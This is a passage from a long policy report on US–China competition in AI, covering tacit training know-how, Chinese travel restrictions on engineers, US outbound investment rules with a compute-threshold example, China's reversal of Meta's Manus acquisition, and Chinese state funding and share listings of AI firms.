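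Training a large AI model involves similar know-how. In 2022 Meta took the unusual step of publishing the logbook its engineers kept while training a language model called OPT-175B on nearly a thousand chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. At other times the model's error shot up instead of falling. The engineers then went back to a copy saved before the trouble and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. They had to judge how far to go back and how much smaller to make the adjustments.

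A normal paper reports the settings that worked and omits most of those that failed. A reader with the same chips might spend weeks repeating those failures, while an engineer who had worked on the original training run could recognise the warning signs early. The logbook shows that people can write down some of this knowledge with effort. Much of the rest is a sense of which experiments are worth the computing time, which is very hard to write down.

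Foreign companies have reason to hire people with this kind of experience. A Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times says American and Japanese projects to separate rare earths in Texas and Australia relied on Chinese specialists to reach the required purity. The columnist uses a pen name and gives no figures, but the claim fits what Collins found.

DeepSeek publishes its model weights and detailed papers, so travel restrictions can protect little about a model it has already released, though they can protect unpublished work on the next one. They also keep engineers' labour in China, which may matter more, because American companies are ahead in most areas and have less to learn from a Chinese engineer than Chinese companies would lose if that engineer left. Travel restrictions cannot stop an engineer from explaining a training method over a video call, although export rules may forbid it.

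### Whether confinement keeps talent in China

The restrictions probably keep most of the people they cover in China. An engineer who needs permission to travel abroad can't easily take a job in California, and leaving for good is even harder if the engineer's family needs permission too.

The restrictions could also encourage people who are not yet covered to leave. Because agencies choose people for their importance, a new graduate can leave freely but may lose that freedom after helping to build one very good model. Bloomberg's May report predicts that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. This is a reasonable inference, but there is no evidence yet that it is happening. The newest conference counts cover 2025, before the reports that staff need prior approval to leave the country.

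Even a small reaction to the restrictions could offset the number of people they keep in China. Suppose, hypothetically, that the list contains 500 people, and one in 25 of them would otherwise emigrate each year. The restrictions then keep 20 people a year in China. If they also lead 20 out of 10,000 younger researchers to leave each year, China loses as many people as it keeps. It would still be keeping experienced engineers and losing beginners, who take little tacit knowledge with them. The harm would come years later, when some of those beginners would have been running laboratories.

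Founders and returnees face a similar choice. If someone leaves an American company to start a business in Beijing and it succeeds, the whole family could now lose its freedom to travel. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI is among those who have made that move, so it could be a serious loss for China if even a few people decide against it. Founders may respond to the Manus case by starting their companies abroad and staying out of China themselves, which would leave Beijing with less influence over them.

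The damage is limited because most Chinese AI graduates already choose to work in China, and uncertainty over American visas makes leaving less attractive to the rest.

### How democracies limit departing staff

Democracies have milder tools, which mostly restrict what people may do with their knowledge and leave them free to travel.

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a rival for a set time after leaving a job. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuse to enforce such clauses. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some researchers from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. Chinese companies also use non-competes, which Chinese labour law generally limits to two years, a year less than the ban in the rare earth pilots.

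US trade-secret law punishes people who take confidential information, as in the case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. Prosecutors must show that a particular secret was taken, which is much easier when someone copied files than when they remember the information. An engineer's general skill is not a trade secret. US courts can take away the passport of someone facing charges, but the government can't do so just because a person has valuable skills.

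American export rules also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee there, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence. The rule keeps some foreign staff away from certain work, but it exempts published research and does not stop anyone from leaving the country.

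The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that democracies should not copy China's coercive controls, and should keep researchers through better funding, a sense of civic purpose and careful research security. Forgoing those controls may expose few extra secrets, because details of a training run lose value quickly when the best open-weight models are only about half a year behind the closed ones. A paid year off before joining a competitor could protect many of the same secrets as an open-ended travel restriction, without giving young researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to be restricted. Engineers could still emigrate once the year was over.

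## American limits on investment in Chinese AI

Most private investment in AI goes to American companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the worldwide total at about $345 billion in 2025. American companies received about $286 billion of it, Chinese companies about $12 billion, and the rest of the world less than $50 billion. These totals exclude what established companies spend from their own profits. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and the equipment in them. The totals also exclude most Chinese state funding, so they understate what China can spend.

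American investors once took part in many of the largest Chinese AI deals. CSET's *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023) found that between 2015 and 2021, 167 American investors joined 401 deals with Chinese AI companies, about 17 per cent of all such deals. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in those years. The Americans contributed only part of that sum, because other investors joined many of the same deals, and public records seldom show how much each investor paid.

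Much of this investment had stopped by the time CSET published its study. Reuters reported in August 2023, using PitchBook data, that American venture capital investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. These figures cover all start-ups, not only AI companies. The American programme that screens investment in Chinese AI took effect only in January 2025.

### From inbound to outbound screening

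The United States has screened investment from abroad for much longer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business and harm national security. It can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block one. A 2018 law extended its powers to some smaller stakes, such as those that would give a foreign investor a board seat or access to technical information at a company that works on critical technology. CFIUS can therefore review a Chinese fund's investment in an American AI company even if the fund isn't trying to take it over. In February 2026, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026), the Treasury Department asked for comments on a faster track for trusted investors from allied and partner countries.

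In 2018, Congress considered outbound investment screening, meaning rules that ban a country's investors from putting money into certain foreign firms or require them to report it. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) recounts that lawmakers weakened or dropped those provisions, partly under pressure from business, and tightened export controls instead. On 9 August 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14105 directed the Treasury to write such rules for semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The resulting Outbound Investment Security Program has been in force since 2 January 2025.

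Unlike CFIUS, the programme makes investors decide for themselves whether the law bans a deal, requires them to report it or does neither. Officials don't examine and approve each deal, but Treasury can fine investors who get it wrong.

### How the rules in force work

The rules apply to "US persons", which the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) defines as American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American who runs a fund in Shanghai is a US person, and so is a Chinese engineer who invests while living in San Jose on a temporary visa.

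An American investor can't avoid the rules by using a foreign subsidiary. If a US person holds more than half of the votes or board votes in a foreign entity, or manages it as general partner or investment adviser, the US person must report the entity's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones. Americans who are executives at independent foreign companies have a narrower duty not to "knowingly direct" a deal that the rules would forbid an American to make. They can comply by staying out of the negotiations, paperwork and decision.

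The investor then has to find out whether the company is a "covered foreign person". To be one, a company must generally have a connection to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and work on one of the listed technologies. It has the connection if it is registered or headquartered in China, has its principal place of business there, or is at least half owned by Chinese people, companies or state bodies. A start-up registered in the Cayman Islands but managed from Beijing is covered. A start-up managed from Singapore and 45 per cent Chinese-owned usually is not, unless the Chinese state controls it in some other way. Founders with American citizenship or permanent residence don't count as Chinese owners.

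A holding company that develops nothing itself is still covered if it has a stake or a board seat in covered companies that account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses.

Investors are responsible for what they know and for what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry." They should question the company, ask for written assurances and check public databases. If a founder avoids questions about military customers, that is a warning sign, and Treasury can count it against an investor who goes ahead anyway.

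The rules cover purchases of shares, debt that can convert into shares, loans that give the lender a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors, joint ventures, and the creation of a new AI business in China. They also cover a stake in a foreign fund if the investor knows the fund is likely to invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology and the fund then does so. They do not cover ordinary bank loans.

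Several kinds of investment are exempt:

- publicly traded shares on any exchange, and American index and mutual funds
- a passive stake of up to $2 million in an investment fund, or a larger one if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for covered deals
- the purchase of every Chinese owner's interest, if the company is no longer covered afterwards
- shares or options that an employee receives as pay
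- payments under a binding commitment from before 2 January 2025

The exemptions for listed shares and passive fund stakes do not apply if the investor gets more influence over a covered company than minority shareholders normally have. The Treasury secretary can also exempt a deal on national interest grounds.

How any remaining deal is treated depends on what the Chinese company does. This table shows the AI categories, with the October 2026 proposal for comparison.

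| The Chinese company develops an AI system that … | Rules in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Ban | Ban |
| took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| the company intends for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics or robot control | Notice | Ban |
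| took more than 10²³ operations to train | Notice | Ban |
| falls into none of these groups | No restriction | Ban |

A deal that would normally need only a notice is banned if the company appears on certain government lists. One of these is the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

### A worked example

An investor can estimate how much compute went into training a language model from its number of active parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, two figures that developers often publish. The estimate counts only active parameters because many large models use just some of their parameters at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

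Take a start-up in Beijing whose model has 30 billion active parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose an American venture capital firm wants to buy 5 per cent of this start-up for $20 million. The company is not on any of the lists, and its model is for general commercial use. The model's training compute is 27 times the threshold for a notice but only 27 per cent of the threshold for a ban. Under the present rules, the firm can buy the stake but must notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. It must give its reasons for investing, the size of its stake and any board seats, the start-up's owners and managers, and the known users of its products. Treasury may send no reply other than an electronic receipt.

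Any of three changes to the facts would turn the notice requirement into a ban. If the start-up had trained the same model mainly on DNA or protein sequences, it would be well over the lower threshold of 10²⁴ operations for such models. A plan to sell the model to the Chinese military would also lead to a ban, whatever the model's size. A larger general-purpose model trained on the same amount of text would cross the main threshold at about 111 billion active parameters.

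The formula leaves out the later training that developers use to improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. For the start-up to cross the threshold, this later training would have to use 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as the original training. Outsiders rarely know how much later training a company has done, so the investor would have to ask the company.

Some leading Chinese models have stayed below the limit. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 was the basis for R1, the reasoning model that caused American technology shares to fall sharply in January 2025. Based on V3's original training alone, an American could have bought a stake in DeepSeek and would only have had to report it. A compute threshold is a poor way to identify the most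 capable developers if some of them can train strong models with less compute.

Under the October 2026 proposal, the $20 million deal would be banned without any calculation, because the start-up develops an AI system.

### The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal

On 18 December 2025, Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. Until then, it had depended on a national emergency that the president had to renew every year. The act's provisions last seven years. They add high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the original three sectors, and extend the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. They also allow but do not require Treasury to publish a database of covered companies, which would save investors some of the work of identifying them.

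On 22 October 2026, Treasury published its proposal for carrying out the act. The public can comment until 7 December, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the new rule would not be retroactive, and the present rules stay in force until Treasury finishes it. Wiley's list of the countries in the proposal does not include Venezuela.

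The proposal would ban investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's name for an AI system. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes this as significantly more restrictive than the present mix of bans and notification requirements. In 2024, Treasury considered and rejected regulating the whole AI sector. Its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, which introduced the present rules, states that a sector-wide rule would cost the economy significantly more. Treasury also wanted to exempt civilian AI that posed no danger to national security.

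Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the reversal to the speed of the technology, which has made it impossible to identify advanced models with a single benchmark. It says the new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. The ban would therefore reach far beyond the laboratories that train large models. A maker of warehouse robots in Shenzhen could lose access to American venture capital even if its software used only a tiny fraction of the compute behind DeepSeek's models.

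The proposal would also make it easier for Treasury to classify a company as Chinese. At present, a company outside China counts as Chinese mainly if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. The proposal would add companies whose management a Chinese person or entity can direct, by contract or otherwise, and companies that do most of their business in China, wherever their official headquarters are. Rhodium Group sees this as a response to the case of Manus, whose move to Singapore made it hard for Treasury to justify its review of an investment by the American firm Benchmark.

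Americans who work for foreign investors would face stricter duties too. The new rule would require them to notify Treasury personally if they knowingly direct a notifiable deal. Every covered AI deal would be banned, so they would have to stay out of those decisions altogether. An American partner at a London fund, for example, could no longer vote on investing in a small Chinese software start-up that the present rules do not cover. However, according to Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026), the COINS Act will exempt them from the ban on knowingly directing deals when their foreign employer buys a limited partner's stake in a non-American fund.

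Investors would keep several exemptions. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude stock purchases. Treasury has also added biotechnology, which the act did not name. The proposal would also ban notifiable deals with companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. This change would matter more to chipmakers than to AI developers, because the proposal would ban investment in AI developers whether or not they are listed.

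### One fine and about 100 notices

Treasury issued its first fine under the programme in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). It fined the American company Amidi $200,000 for failing to report an investment of $92,478. Amidi is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, which runs programmes for start-ups. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi made the investment in April 2025, when it bought a stake in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots.

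The investment was legal, but Amidi was fined for failing to file a notice. Treasury said it found the deal through its regular monitoring of the market. The fine was more than twice the size of the investment, so failing to report even a small stake can be expensive. A $200,000 fine is minor for a large fund, but the maximum civil penalty for larger deals rises to twice the deal's value. Treasury can also force investors to sell stakes bought in breach of a ban. Under the proposal, the Noematrix investment would probably be banned, because it involves AI and exceeds $50,000.

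Investors have filed far fewer notices than the U.S. Treasury expected. In 2024 it predicted 318 a year, or about 560 over 21 months. It received about 100 in that time, for chips and AI together, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

Notices may have fallen short of Treasury's forecast because the forecast was too high, as Treasury had no earlier programme to go by. Investors may also have given up on deals they could legally have made, to avoid the legal costs and the risk of a mistake. Treasury expected each notice to take 50 to 90 hours of work, which is a lot for a stake of $90,000. Other investors may have failed to report their deals, as Amidi did. Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that may have been banned or gone unreported, but it has not published how many it found. The number of notices also doesn't measure how many deals the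 programme prevented.

### What American investors bring besides money

In its 2024 rule, the U.S. Treasury argues that American investments often bring benefits besides money, such as prestige, help with management, contacts with other investors and potential recruits, and access to markets. A well-known backer can make it easier for a start-up to hire an experienced engineer or raise its next round of funding. Treasury's argument for screening therefore does not depend on China being short of money.

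There is good evidence that investors can help companies in this way. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) studied what happened when new airline routes shortened the trip between American venture capital firms and the companies they had backed. The companies then produced more patents and became more likely to go public. Since the investors had chosen these companies before the routes opened, closer involvement explains the improvement better than skill at choosing promising companies.

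The CSET figures fit this theory but don't prove it. Deals with an American investor raised about $100 million on average, compared with about $37 million for the rest. American backing may have attracted other investors, or the Americans may have preferred large companies that were already raising a lot of money. The averages are also rough because some deals have no published value.

Chinese AI companies depend less on American investors for advice now that China has plenty of experienced investors of its own. In June 2023 the American firm Sequoia Capital announced that it would separate from its Chinese branch, which became HongShan. The people who had spent years advising Chinese founders stayed in the business. A Chinese start-up that loses an American investor can therefore find similar advice at home, though perhaps fewer contacts among American customers and recruits.

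The best example for critics of the limits is DeepSeek, which developed its early models with money from its founder's hedge fund and no outside venture capital. A ban on American investment would not have slowed it. But most Chinese AI start-ups don't have a hedge fund behind them. Companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai need outside investors, whether American or not, because they spend far more than they earn.

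Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, gave the Associated Press a different argument for screening, saying that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". If that is right, the exemption for listed shares is a large gap. MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Americans can generally buy their shares there without notifying Treasury, unless another law forbids it. When they buy from an existing shareholder, the money goes to that shareholder, but strong demand raises the share price and makes it cheaper for the company to raise more money. When the company sells new shares, it receives the money directly. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that Treasury revised its guidance on such offerings in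 December 2025.

The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to withhold advice and contacts, because someone who owns a few thousand shares doesn't help a company recruit engineers. The Congressional Research Service asks whether passive investments could still help China develop technology with military uses. Cash could be worth more than advice to a company whose largest expense is compute, provided it can find chips to buy or rent. The proposal would stop an American from investing $100,000 in a Chinese robotics start-up but let a pension fund buy many millions of dollars' worth of MiniMax shares.

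### Why American venture capital left

Most of the fall in American investment came before Biden signed the order restricting it. Investment dropped by about 70 per cent between 2021 and 2022 and continued to decline in the first months of 2023. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and global venture funding fell by about 35 per cent that year, according to the data company Crunchbase. The 70 and 35 per cent figures come from different databases, but they suggest that the global downturn accounts for about half of the fall in American investment in China.

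Beijing's own policies probably caused much of the rest. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from going public days before its shares were due to trade. In 2021 they investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it had listed in New York. Venture capitalists make most of their money when a company goes public or another company buys it, so investors who could no longer count on a New York listing had much less reason to back Chinese start-ups. China's long pandemic lockdowns also hurt its economy and made it hard for foreigners to visit the companies they might invest in.

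American politics probably contributed as well. Members of Congress had been proposing outbound restrictions for several years, and a start-up usually takes years to repay its investors, so a fund might reasonably have held back in 2022 for fear of a ban in 2025. This effect would be hard to separate from the others. One test would be whether American investors left faster than European or Japanese ones, who faced the same Chinese market without the threat of an American ban.

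The programme may matter more now than when it began, because Chinese AI companies have become attractive to investors again. DeepSeek's success showed that these companies could compete, and the Hong Kong listings of 2026 showed that investors could cash out. Benchmark invested in Manus in 2025, when the programme was already in force, so at least one leading American firm was willing to return. The programme could therefore prevent a recovery in American investment even though it did not cause the original fall.

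### What a ban would cost the United States

A complete ban on AI investment would remove one of the government's sources of information. Treasury learns from investors' notices who owns and manages a Chinese company, what it makes and who uses its products. In 2024 Treasury counted this information among the programme's main benefits, because officials could follow where American money was going and adjust the rules. Under the proposal, investors would have no lawful AI deals of this kind to report, except any that Treasury exempted.

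The loss would be modest. About 100 notices in 21 months is fewer than five a month, and some concern chips, where notices would continue. The notices cover only companies that took American money, so they leave out developers such as DeepSeek, which long had no outside investors. American intelligence agencies and researchers can also study Chinese companies through other sources, including their papers, stock market filings and published models. Investors would also lose some knowledge of these companies, since a partner who sits on a start-up's board learns far more about its plans than a notice contains.

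Investors from other countries could replace the Americans, a concern business groups have raised since the programme's early days. In 2024, for example, Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in Z.ai. An American ban gives such investors less competition for the best deals, and the Chinese company still gets its money. A Gulf investor can also introduce the company to customers in a region that is spending heavily on AI.

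The United States therefore needs other governments to adopt similar rules, and the COINS Act directs the administration to encourage them. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use its trade agreements to press its partners to adopt such rules. Few governments have done much. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU countries to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, but it did not propose a ban. European governments may hesitate to give up business in China for a policy that would work only if most other investors joined in.

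## China's control over foreign capital and its own funding of AI

The Chinese government also acts to keep American money out of Chinese AI. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that Meta had bought four months earlier for about $2 billion. It has since made it harder for founders to move their companies abroad. Over the same months, Chinese investors, some of them state-owned, put record sums into DeepSeek.

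### How Manus moved to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces its history. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022, built the early version. A sister company of the same name appeared in Singapore around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025, and within three months the American firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment and taken a board seat.

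That summer the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It also laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Many Chinese start-ups have set up holding companies abroad. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this gives them access to foreign capital and looser rules on data and technology, while they still draw on engineers and customers in China.

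On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. By then it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Ten days after the announcement, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law. A reported travel ban on Manus executives followed in March, though *The Wall Street Journal* described it as guidance rather than a formal exit ban.

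On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced a decision on the foreign acquisition of Manus. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the decision prohibits the investment and orders the parties to revoke the deal. According to the law firm O'Melveny, China had never before used its security review to undo a completed purchase.

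### The legal basis

China has had detailed rules for reviewing foreign investment on security grounds since 2021. A foreign investor must notify the authorities before taking control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important internet services or key technologies. Owning less than half of the shares can count as control if the investor strongly influences management, staffing or technology. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. If they prohibit a deal that has already closed, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

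It is less obvious why these rules apply when an American company buys a Singaporean one. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the decision refers to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company. Chambers infers that the regulators treated the product, the technology and the team as one project that had begun in China and stayed Chinese wherever the company was registered. This is plausible, but the decision gives no reasons and does not specify how strong a company's ties to China must be for the rules to apply.

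The commerce ministry also mentioned the rules on technology exports, data transfers and Chinese investment abroad, but the government has not publicly found that Manus broke any of them. Zhou believes the deal raised serious concerns about technology exports. Chambers is more cautious, because the most relevant entry in China's export catalogue covers speech and AI interface technology only when it is designed for Chinese or minority languages, and Manus sold mainly to customers abroad.

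Chinese law does not allow appeals against security review decisions, so a buyer has to persuade officials before they decide. By contrast, when the US Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban, Congress published its reasons and ByteDance was able to challenge the law in court, though it lost at the Supreme Court.

### What Meta could and could not give back

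Meta began to separate the businesses in June. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta put up a data firewall and told its staff to phase out Manus. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a planned $2 billion buyback by early investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, the former Chinese branch of Sequoia Capital. On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had generated since the sale.

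The technology was harder to return. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* notes that Meta had already built it into its own products. A firewall can stop further transfers, but Meta's engineers had more than five months to study the system and can't unlearn how it works.

The order also did not require Manus to move its staff back to China. It called for a return to the situation before the purchase, when Manus was already run from Singapore. China prevented an American company from owning Manus, but did not recover the jobs that had left in 2025.

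Manus survived Meta's exit. Its annualised revenue reportedly rose from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million by June. In October its parent company announced an investment of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The figure in that title is in Singapore dollars.

China's power over Meta probably came from the company's advertising revenue as well as the review rules. Meta's annual report for 2024 shows about $18 billion in revenue from advertisers in China, 11 per cent of its total, so defying Beijing could have cost the company far more than Manus was worth.

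### New limits on American money and on moving abroad

Three days before the Manus decision, Bloomberg reported that regulators had told several private technology companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. The companies included the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, according to The Edge Singapore, which carried the report. Officials had also reportedly decided to require approval before American investors could buy ByteDance shares from existing owners, but according to a Reuters correction, they had not necessarily told the company.

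The government has not published a rule requiring companies to get approval for American investment. In May an NDRC spokesman said, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment," as Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. That statement could be true even if the requirement exists, since a company that needs approval for American money could still take other foreign money. But the evidence for the requirement comes from anonymous sources.

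The limits on moving a company abroad are public. The State Council's Regulation on Outbound Investment took effect on 1 July 2026. The cabinet had approved it on 17 April, ten days before the Manus decision, so it was not simply a reaction to that case. Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains how it reaches each step of what lawyers call a "Singapore wash":

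- A founder who transfers Chinese technology, data or intellectual property to a holding company in Singapore is making an outbound investment, even if no cash leaves China.
- If the transfer may affect national security, the authorities can review it, and they can also review a later sale of the foreign company.
- Sending engineers abroad or training foreign staff counts as a technology transfer, so it needs a licence if the technology is restricted.

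The regulation covers individuals as well as companies. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) warns that the regulation may apply even to a founder who is not a Chinese citizen, if running the business requires regular stays in China. The authorities can order the sale of an investment after a deal has closed.

The threat of having to undo the sale is a much stronger deterrent than the fines, which are between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the investment. On a $100 million transfer, the maximum fine would be $1 million, which a founder expecting a $2 billion sale could easily afford.

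The State Council left many details to its ministries. The NDRC's revised measures on outbound investment took effect on 1 December 2026 and replaced rules from 2017. Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026) says the measures confirm that individual residents count as investors and improve the reporting of large reinvestments abroad.

Founders can still sell their products to foreign customers. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, titled a commentary *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, draws a harsher lesson in International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*: "if you start in China, you stay in China". Founders who hope to sell their company to an American one are safer assuming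 that Clark is right. A company that has already done its research in Beijing can't change that, but a founder who has not yet started can register and hire abroad from the first day.

### State funds, cities and large companies

China has several substitutes for foreign capital, but they have provided less money than announced. Government guidance funds are the broadest substitute. A ministry, province or city puts in part of the money and asks state companies, banks and private investors to add the rest. Professional managers then buy shares in promising companies. In a 2021 study, CSET counted 1,741 guidance funds as of early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 per cent of the target, and not all of that had reached companies.

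Two national funds are more specialised. In May 2024, the chip fund, often called the Big Fund, registered a third phase with capital of 344 billion yuan. Six large state banks promised about a third of that capital and have up to ten years to pay. The national AI fund was set up in January 2025 and has 60 billion yuan in committed capital.

Cities compete to attract AI companies with investments, cheap offices and vouchers for computing time. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a combined 1.8 billion yuan in Z.ai. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers that cover part of the cost of training models. This competition can waste money when several cities fund similar projects. In January 2025, the State Council told local governments not to create funds just to lure companies from elsewhere.

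Large technology companies also invest their ample cash in start-ups and their own data centres. The table compares promises with later stages of funding. A dollar was worth about 6.7 yuan in November 2026.

| Source of money | Announced, billions of yuan | Raised, contributed or spent |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds, all industries, early 2020 | 11,000 | 4,760 raised |
| National venture capital guidance fund, launched December 2025 | 1,000, including money it hopes to attract | 100 from the central government |
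| Big Fund, third phase | 344 | Shareholders pay in over several years |
| National AI fund | 60 | Less than 15 in DeepSeek's first round |
| Alibaba, AI and cloud infrastructure over three years from 2025 | 380 | About 120 in the year to September 2025 |

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in 2026, raised about 50 billion yuan. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The national AI fund, JD.com, NetEase and any others shared the remaining 15 billion, which is therefore an upper limit on the national fund's contribution.

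State investors may choose companies reasonably well. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Beraja, Peng and colleagues, compared Chinese government funds with private ones. The government funds invested across more regions and chose companies that looked weaker at the time but later grew faster. Private investors often followed the government's lead. However, these companies started from a lower point, which makes fast growth easier, and a local government can also help a company it partly owns by buying its products.

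### Listing in Hong Kong and Shanghai

Chinese AI and chip companies have also raised money by listing shares. The chip designer Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan in December 2025 on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Z.ai and MiniMax together raised about $1.2 billion in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek has hired a broker to prepare for a STAR listing but has not set a date.

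Many start-ups with foreign investors had planned to list as "red chips". In this arrangement, a holding company in a place such as the Cayman Islands controls the business in China. Investors buy shares in the holding company, so foreigners can invest in dollars under familiar law. Since March 2023, red chips have needed approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) to list abroad.

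In November 2026 the CSRC told law firms that a red chip created after March 2023 must move its legal home to China before listing outside the mainland, including in Hong Kong and New York, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. StepFun has been preparing such a move.

Moving a company's legal home to mainland China takes time and money, because investors have to exchange their offshore shares for shares in a mainland company and may owe tax on the exchange. A foreign fund must then get its proceeds out through China's currency controls. The company can still list in Hong Kong afterwards, so the rule mainly gives Chinese authorities more control over the company and its foreign investors.

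Approvals had already become rare. The CSRC let only six red chips list in Hong Kong between January and late November 2026. That is a steep fall from 2025, when the number was 50 by one count and no more than about 26 going by figures from the law firm Han Kun. Overall, companies raised HK$404 billion (about $52 billion) in Hong Kong in the first ten months of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Since September, the CSRC has also slowed approvals for AI, chip and robot companies after a surge of speculation in their shares.

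### Funding since the Manus decision

The largest deals show no shortage of money. DeepSeek initially sought 50 billion yuan in its second round but reportedly raised about 105.5 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports, citing company records, that the new investors' joint vehicle owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, which is valued at 615.5 billion yuan. That stake is worth 106.5 billion, which supports the reported total, although the records do not show whether every investor has paid.

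DeepSeek's two funding rounds total about $23 billion, or $20 billion without Liang's own contribution. Some of the new investors are state-owned, including China Mobile, which provided about 8 billion yuan, or about 7.7 per cent of the second round. Even so, the total is well above Stanford's figure of $12 billion for private investment in all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

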